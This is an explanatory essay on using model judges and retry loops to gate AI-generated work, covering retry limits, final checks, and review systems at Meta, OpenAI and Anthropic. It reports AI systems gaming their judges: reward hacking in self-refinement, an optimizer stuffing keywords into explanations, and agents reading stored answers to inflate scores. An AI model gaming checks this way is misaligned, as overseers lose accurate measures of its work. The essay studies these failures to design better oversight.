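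Researchers looked for the best limit on attempts by giving a loop one point for a correct program, a penalty for a false approval, and nothing if no attempt passed. They generated 200 programs per problem, shuffled the order 1,000 times, and averaged the score for every limit up to 200. The best limit was often below ten, even when computing was free. When the penalty for a false approval was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

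The Code Llama and Command models were exceptions, for which false approvals rose only slowly with the number of attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The invented numbers in the table are close to their data. Llama 3.1 8B had an 87% chance of writing a correct program on the 58% of problems that were easy, and a 13% chance on the 42% that were hard. About 25% of wrong programs passed the tests. When the retry model uses these values, the best limit is three attempts or fewer for penalties between 0.7 and 2.

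False approvals also limit what retries can achieve. In the worked example the limit is 63%, so a worker that got 64% of tasks right on the first attempt, with no gate, would deliver more good work than this worker with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found real cases where weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they tried.

Iyengar's later analysis confirms that gates behave differently with different workers, although it reuses public samples, many from the same old models. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that the unit tests caught fell from 98.5% for Vicuna-7B to 69% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the earlier finding that weaker models do worse under the same tests. A weak model's errors are easier to catch, but it makes so many more of them that more of its approved programs are still wrong. If a weak worker is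 right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, those catch rates would leave about 12% of the weak worker's approved programs wrong and 3% of the strong one's.

A team that upgrades its worker therefore needs to measure the gate again. If the judge gives scores, a new threshold may be enough. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker worker under 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the models passed more of the stronger worker's wrong answers than of the weaker worker's. The difference disappeared when the threshold was reset for each worker so that 90% of right answers passed.

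The threshold should also depend on the number of attempts. In another of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent resolved 32.5% of software issues in one attempt. Withholding the patches that a judge scored below 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, since the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method selected no gate for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. In these figures, a wrong patch counts as no worse than a missing one, which favours leaving the gate out. Even so, a strict judge's false rejections do less damage when the worker can try again.

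### What to do when the attempts run out

Some pipelines, including the Honegumi code, end the loop by approving the third draft unread after two rejections. In the worked example, about 24% of tasks reach a third draft. Almost all of these tasks are hard, so only about 12% of the third drafts are good.

| Policy, per 100 tasks | Good work delivered | Bad work delivered | Not delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
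| Two attempts, then end in failure | 55.9 | 20.3 | 23.8 |
| Three reviewed attempts, then end in failure | 58.7 | 25.5 | 15.8 |
| Two reviewed attempts, then approve the third unread | 58.8 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Retry without limit | 63.4 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Two attempts, then escalate to a person who gets it right | 79.7 | 20.3 | 0 |

Approving the third draft unread raises the number of bad results delivered from 20 to 41 and adds 3 good ones. A third review would have kept nearly all of those 3 and stopped three-quarters of the additional bad ones. Even retrying without limit delivers more good results and fewer bad ones than approving the third draft unread.

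If the pipeline delivers the third draft whatever the verdict, having the judge read it makes no difference. Zhao and colleagues analyse a loop like this, which keeps the last attempt when the judge has rejected them all. It makes the same number of calls as a loop that ends in failure at the same limit, so the two cost the same.

If a deadline forces the pipeline to release a draft and the judge gives scores, the pipeline can keep every draft and release the one with the highest score, which may not be the last. On the software issues, this beat every fixed threshold that Iyengar tried when there were at least two attempts. But on graduate-level science questions, picking the answer with the highest combined score from several judges and reward models got only about 43% right, compared with 46% to 49% using a single judge's approvals. The released draft should carry a note that it failed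 review.

Escalation gives the best result in the table, but it takes up someone's time. Suppose a person can finish any task correctly, and the time they spend is worth half as much as the result. Escalating after the first rejection is then better than a second attempt, unless the harm from a false approval is less than 4% of the value of a good result. If people are scarce, the second attempt looks much better.

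A third option is to change something before trying again. In the table, a hard task is assumed to stay hard, but replanning (as in the wrong-year case) or switching to a stronger worker could raise the chance of a good draft.

### When the worker learns what the judge approves

In most review loops the worker sees the judge's criticism, so the attempts are not independent. Criticism can raise *p*, the chance of a good draft, as intended, but it can also raise *b*, the chance that a bad draft passes. If the judge objects that a growth figure "lacks support", the worker may check the filing or just add a confident phrase such as "as reported in the company's filing". Either could satisfy a judge that doesn't look up the figure.

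On the hard tasks above, 30% of approved drafts are good. If criticism doubles the approval rate on bad drafts from 25% to 50%, *p* has to rise from 10% to 18% to keep that share at 30%. The approval rate goes up whether or not the work has improved, so the team can't use it to measure improvement.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means a system gets better scores from an imperfect measure without getting better at the task. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that it can happen within a conversation, without any training. They had a model rewrite 23 college application essays five times each, using scores and advice from a judge. The same model was both writer and judge, first GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. Readers with a humanities background scored the essays under the same rubric, without seeing the conversation.

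With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high while the readers' scores levelled off and then fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric where both sets of scores rose steadily. The gap between judge and readers was smaller with GPT-4, and the readers' scores for its later versions were rising. Both models are long out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the gap would be now.

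Pan and colleagues also had a second copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the readers'. The model could apparently still judge the essays reasonably well, but not when it could see the conversation that had produced them. When the author and judge saw different amounts of the history, the difference between the judge's scores and the readers' was no longer statistically significant.

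*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), a more recent test, gives a weaker result than its headline figure suggests. It ran each of 984 papers submitted to computational linguistics conferences through ten rounds of review and editing, using Qwen3.6-35B, a 2026 model, as both reviewer and editor. When the model could make only cosmetic edits, 36% of papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one.

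But when the same model scored the unedited papers again, 27% of the scores went up and 28% went down. Much of the change in scores was therefore due to chance, though the cosmetic edits did produce a small average gain that chance doesn't explain. An editor allowed to fabricate evidence did no better, with 36% up and 28% down, perhaps because the changes made the papers inconsistent or because the model tended not to invent results. No people reviewed the edited papers, so some of the gains may reflect clearer writing.

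Chance also helps bad work through a gate, because a loop that stops at the first approval benefits from every lucky score.

The clearest recent example of gaming a judge comes from Wahi's work on contract review, in which an optimizer rewrote an agent's prompt to improve several scores. One score came from a judge that compared the agent's explanations with a reference and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a standard passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects in contracts. Earlier edits had not steered the optimizer towards the keywords, and Wahi concludes that it found them because using them was an easier way to raise the score than improving the analysis. This loop was optimizing a prompt for use on many cases, which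 gives more opportunity for gaming than three attempts at one summary.

### A final check outside the loop

The best protection is a final check that plays no part in the retries. It reads only the sources and the draft that the loop has approved. If it rejects the draft, the task fails or goes to a person. The pipeline never returns the check's objections to the worker, because that would make the check another judge in the loop.

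Suppose the worked example allows three attempts and then adds a final check that has the same two rates as the judge and independent errors.

| Policy, per 100 tasks | Good work delivered | Bad work delivered |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no final check | 47.5 | 12.5 |
| Three attempts, no final check | 58.7 | 25.5 |
| Three attempts and an independent final check | 55.7 | 6.4 |
| The same, but the final check always misses half of the loop's false approvals | 55.7 | 16.0 |

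With an independent check, three attempts deliver more good work and less bad work than one unchecked attempt. The last row is probably closer to what a second language model would achieve. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight judges. Using the majority verdict from nine judge calls instead of one verdict lowered the catch rate from 49% to 47%. The same change helped on the science questions, so a team has to measure the benefit on its own work.

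A final check is more likely to make different errors if it works differently from the judge. For the financial summary, ordinary code could extract the figures and compare them with the filing. When only a model can check the work, it should at least start without the conversation, as in Pan and colleagues' experiment. It can also work out its own answer before comparing that answer with the draft. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models against judges that had no reference answer, and found that the training led them toward convincing wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own answer first raised its catch rate from 28% to 99%. This method suits questions with short answers, but a judge that can't solve the problem might well reject good work.

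Held-out criteria, which only the final check applies, serve the same purpose. A separate measure of whether the agent found the right defects exposed the keyword trick. Fresh test cases alone probably would not have, because the same judge would have rewarded the same keywords on them. The worker should still know every requirement. For example, a writer can know that every figure must match the filing without knowing which figures the final check will compare.

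A few impossible tasks are also useful for testing a retry loop. Wahi's agents once scored 100% on 47 contract cases, which was suspicious because one case accidentally had a reference answer that the agents could not have reached by honest analysis. They had been reading stored answers, and they scored 68.1% without access to those files. The equivalent test for a retry loop is to request a summary of results that the company hasn't published yet. If the loop ever approves one, either the judge is missing something basic or the worker has found a way past it.

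The last safeguard is a low limit on retries, since every round of criticism gives the worker more information about what the judge will accept. This is part of the reason PROCTOR allows only three attempts. Given the arithmetic above and the results from Stroebl and colleagues, one or two retries is a sensible starting point, but the right number depends on the tasks. Iyengar's planning method bases its choice on a labelled pilot, in which the worker makes several attempts at each task and the team records both the judge's verdicts and whether the attempts were actually correct. Its best version came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting, while each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

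A simpler version is to run the real loop on a sample of tasks, label the approved drafts, and calculate what share are good among first, second and third attempts. If that share falls from 79% to 35%, as in the worked example, the team can see where to stop. Sometimes it is best to allow no retries. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested several ways of retrying flagged answers on 1,319 questions, and the best raised accuracy only from 27.8% to 29.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

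## When is a model judge worth having, and what should it not decide alone?

Some pipelines do better with no judge at all. A judge is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the good work it rejects and the cost of running it. Per draft, the balance is:

net benefit = share bad × catch rate × harm of a false approval − share good × false-rejection rate × cost of a false rejection − cost of a review

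In the financial-summary example, the judge has a catch rate of 70% and a false-rejection rate of 10%, and a false approval does 20 times as much harm as redoing a good draft. If a review uses a fifth of the resources needed to redo a draft, the judge is worth having when more than about 2% of drafts are bad. For a summary that only colleagues read, a false approval might do twice as much harm as redoing a good draft. The threshold would then be 20%, which is the share of bad drafts in the example, so using the judge would be no better than going without it.

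A model judge's delay can matter more than the money it costs. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) added a language model reviewer to a deterministic system for detecting ransomware. The reviewer looked at 31% of 12,439 cases. F1 (a combined measure of missed threats and false alarms) rose by 0.004, while the average cost per case roughly doubled. The slowest 5% of decisions took at least 22 seconds, up from at least 0.2 seconds, which is enough time for ransomware to encrypt many files.

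*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for checking citations, found that language models cost about 100 times as much as rule-based tools. Running the model as an agent multiplied the cost by another two to five without a matching gain. The paper concludes that checking citations with a model is worthwhile mainly where errors are common or where a person filters out the false alarms.

A model judge can also create work. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had one change go through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The team also had a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

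Farrag found that judges made more false rejections when they also had to explain and fix the code. The increase ranged from 2.6 points (GPT-6 Luna) to 8.3 points (Qwen 3.8 Flash), and the judges caught hardly any more bugs. A retry needs the explanation, though. A gate could ask for only a verdict first and request an explanation only after a rejection, but a team should test that arrangement before relying on it.

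### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

A model judge can stop being worth using because the worker improves. In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of building whole web applications with three agents, and the model changed during the project.

The planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification. The generator (the worker) built the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator (the judge) agreed on the criteria for finished work, which numbered 27 in one sprint.

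The evaluator then used a browser tool to click through the running application as a user would, testing the interface, the server and the database. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each with a hard threshold. If any score fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed feedback.

The engineer saw early versions of the evaluator find real faults, conclude that they were unimportant, and approve the work. They also tested superficially, so subtler bugs got through. The engineer read the evaluator's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed the prompt to correct them. After several rounds the grading became reasonable, but the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. Anthropic's account gives no catch rate or false-rejection rate, so the evidence that the tuning worked is the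 engineer's opinion.

To see what the full system added, the engineer gave it and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, and the full system cost over 20 times as much. The single agent's tool looked plausible, but its games did not respond to any input. The full system produced a game that worked, though one level contained a wall too high to jump.

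This was one run of each, and the full system also had a planner, which turned the sentence into a specification with 16 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. An earlier experiment on web page design gives some reason to doubt that all of it did. Even the first drafts in that experiment, written before any feedback, were noticeably better than the model's unprompted work, apparently because the generator's prompt contained the grading criteria.

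When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed parts of the system one at a time. These included the sprints, so the evaluator now reviewed the whole build at the end. The evaluator had become overhead on tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, but it still found serious gaps on harder ones.

One of these was a music production program, which took about four hours and $124 to build. In its first review, the evaluator reported that several core features were only for display. For example, users could not drag clips along the timeline. In the second, it found that the audio recording button switched on and off but still captured no sound. The evaluator was less help with the music itself, because the model can't hear.

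Whether a judge is worth having therefore depends on the worker and the task. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so the tasks that warrant a judge have probably changed again. After each upgrade, a team can run the new worker on a sample of real tasks without the judge and count the bad results.

### Deterministic checks first

A test script could also have pressed the record button and looked for a sound file. If code can settle a question, a model judge is slower and less reliable.

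*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Checking whether a disclosure went out in time means comparing two dates, which code does in microseconds and a judge in seconds, so using a judge wastes a model call. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Code that looks for any mention of a conflict would be close to a stub that always approves, because it would pass every disclosure that contains one without anyone assessing whether the firm complied.

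Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, build this division into an agent's control loop. They borrow the V-model from software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a test of the same scope, and apply it at three levels: the request, the plan and the single step. At each level, deterministic checks run first, and a judge reviews only work that has passed them. Ordinary code enforces both verdicts, much as a failed mechanical check in PROCTOR blocked a patch regardless of the judge's verdict. A rejection sends the work back to the level where the fault arose. If a level reaches its rejection limit, the agent declines to answer and names that level.

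The pilot tested part of the design on five questions that each required chaining four facts from a set of paragraphs. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, filled every role.

| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Deterministic checks, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Deterministic checks and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Deterministic checks, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 |

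The deterministic checks made 24 rejections, 8 of which led to a correction. The judge of answers made 3, one of which did.

The plan judge rejected all five plans it saw, usually because the plan did not guarantee that two things were the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so no revision could have passed. The rejections still raised the score, as a stub that rejected every plan would have, because the agent then went ahead without a plan. Runs without a plan got 12 of 15 right, while runs that followed one got 1 of 12.

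The pilot is weak evidence that the checks themselves made the difference, because the versions with checks also had safeguards on the loop. One safeguard stopped the agent from repeating the same action, and Afoud and Wu point out that it alone may have prevented the endless repetition that made the first two versions fail. The sample is also smaller than it looks. Afoud and Wu report that second runs of the version without a planner repeated the first exactly, so its 8 correct answers are 4 questions answered twice.

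Afoud and Wu's practical advice doesn't depend on those numbers. The judge's one useful catch was an answer consisting of a literal placeholder, which all seven answer checks had passed. Writing a check for it afterwards took three lines of code. Afoud and Wu suggest running a judge while building a system, turning each recurring catch into code, and keeping the judge in production for faults that code can't express. They saw such faults in informal runs with larger models, where the deterministic checks passed fluent answers that the evidence did not support and the judge rejected them.

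Running cheap checks first also saves money because the gate can stop at the first failure. Zhao and colleagues show that this cuts the cost of reviewing but not of false rejections, since the worker still has to make another attempt.

### Meta's RADAR

At Meta, a model judge can approve code changes without any human reviewer, but only after rules and a risk score have limited which changes it may approve. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). Meta built it because reviewers could not keep up. In a year, the number of changes per developer had risen by 51% and the size of each change had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI agents.

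A change written by an AI tool normally has to pass three layers:

- Rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law, and tools without a good record. For one large group of tools, that means no production incidents in the past 60 days.
- A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Tools with an established safety record can submit the safest 50% of changes, and others the safest 20%. For changes written by people, which go through a similar process, the default is 5%.
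- A language model reads the change and looks for safe patterns, such as removing dead code, and for signs of risk. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident to approve, and one sign of risk is enough to reject.

A failure at any layer sends the change to a person. Even after a tool's change is approved, a delay gives people time to reject it. Some purely mechanical changes skip the judge because people have already vetted the code that generates them.

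RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, at a peak of about 25,000 a day, and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this probably means that changes reviewed by people took more than four times as long.

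The incident rate is weak evidence about the judge, because the first two layers select changes that were unlikely to cause incidents anyway. Adams and colleagues say, for example, that using the risk score to flag 10% of changes could catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Even before a language model reviewed any code, the flagged changes would be more than 13 times as likely to cause incidents as the rest. RADAR's cut-offs are stricter than that, and the rules remove more of the risk.

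Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They calculate both rates per change reviewed, not per change landed, and do not report a catch rate for the judge. Meta could measure the judge's contribution by having people review a random sample of the changes the judge approves.

Other companies have adopted similar designs. Vercel, a web hosting company, reports in *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review, which puts the likely revert rate below 0.6%. That rate, too, applies only to changes already rated low-risk. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, now has an open-source version of RADAR called GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). In its plans for the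 tool, PyTorch (2026) limited automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files.

### OpenAI's reviewer and the price of few false alarms

RADAR's judge can reject readily because a person looks at whatever it rejects. OpenAI made the opposite choice for a reviewer that comments on developers' code, accepting that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give this formula for the value of a comment:

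P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. If half the comments are correct, a comment is worth making when the bug would waste more than 25 minutes if missed. That threshold rises to 145 minutes if only one comment in ten is correct.

With the same numbers, the formula still favours a comment that has only a 1% chance of being right if the bug would take up 100 hours. Trębacz and colleagues argue for few false alarms mainly because developers bypass a noisy tool, which then catches nothing. When training models to write code, the researchers instead put catching mistakes first and accept extra false alarms.

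By October 2025 the reviewer was handling every change inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 changes a day from outside it. It commented on 36% of the changes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written entirely by itself. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, and after 53% of the comments on code written by people. More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive.

None of these figures is an error rate, because developers may act on a trivial comment or dismiss a correct one. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled several comments that looked wrong until an hour's investigation proved them right. The figures also leave out bugs the reviewer didn't mention. Trębacz and colleagues describe the drop in bugs caught as modest, and warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. That would be a worse mistake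 with a reviewer tuned to comment sparingly, because a review without comments is then weaker evidence that the code is sound.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) measured this trade-off. Its cautious reviewers found 12% to 20% of the known issues in a set of code changes, and 25% to 38% of their comments matched a known issue. Two reviewers that commented more found 23% to 29% of the issues, but only 7% to 8% of their comments matched one. Some of the unmatched comments may have identified real issues that nobody had recorded.

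Better evidence can help a model reviewer catch more problems while raising fewer false alarms. When OpenAI let its reviewer search the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Newer models can also find more bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the best reviewer named 71.9% of known bugs in its top five comments, up from 47.7% for a model five months older. The best reviewer did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that depend on distant parts of the code, and results on private company code were up to 25.5 points lower. The test did not measure false alarms.

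Several of these tools can now approve or block changes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call", but Claude can now approve changes in some repositories. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that GitHub's Copilot can too. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer can now block engineers' code, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026). A reviewer tuned to leave useful comments needs new tests before it takes on these decisions. Once it can approve changes, there may no longer be a human reviewer to find the bugs it misses.

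### Choosing what the judge may decide

The choice depends on whether code can test the work, whether someone can undo a mistake, and how much harm a mistake does.

| Can code test it? | Can someone undo a mistake? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either way | The deterministic check, which the judge can't overrule |
| No | Yes, cheaply | The judge alone, or nobody if the worker is rarely wrong |
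| No | Yes, but at a high cost | The judge for low-risk work, a person for the rest |
| No | No, and the harm is serious | The judge may reject, but only a person may approve |

One pipeline can use several rows. For the financial summary, code should compare the figures with the filing, and a judge can look for claims the filing doesn't support. Nobody can unsend the email to clients, so a person should approve it, at least when a wrong claim could lead someone to trade. If the pipeline posted the summary to an internal page instead, the judge could approve it alone because the team could correct mistakes later.

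Making mistakes easier to undo can help more than making the judge stricter. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process in which open findings from the AI reviewers block a change, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must also approve it. Anthropic's staff use new features before the public does, and the team can switch features off quickly. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The process may have contributed to these results, but other things could also have changed in those months.

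Every AI reviewer in that process is Claude, which also writes about 90% of the code. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) checked 51 cases where a second model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and in 29 of them the second model found a serious bug. These are one developer's logs, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. Still, a team that lets a judge approve work alone has good reason to choose a different model from the one that did the work.

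Teams can put these decisions in a file that code enforces. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a codebase, and where Claude may approve. If several rules match a change, the strictest one applies.

The judge rejects 22 summaries in 100, few enough for an analyst to read each one against the filing. If the analyst also had to approve the other 78, they would probably start to skim, so the team should require approval only for the summaries where a mistake would do the most harm.
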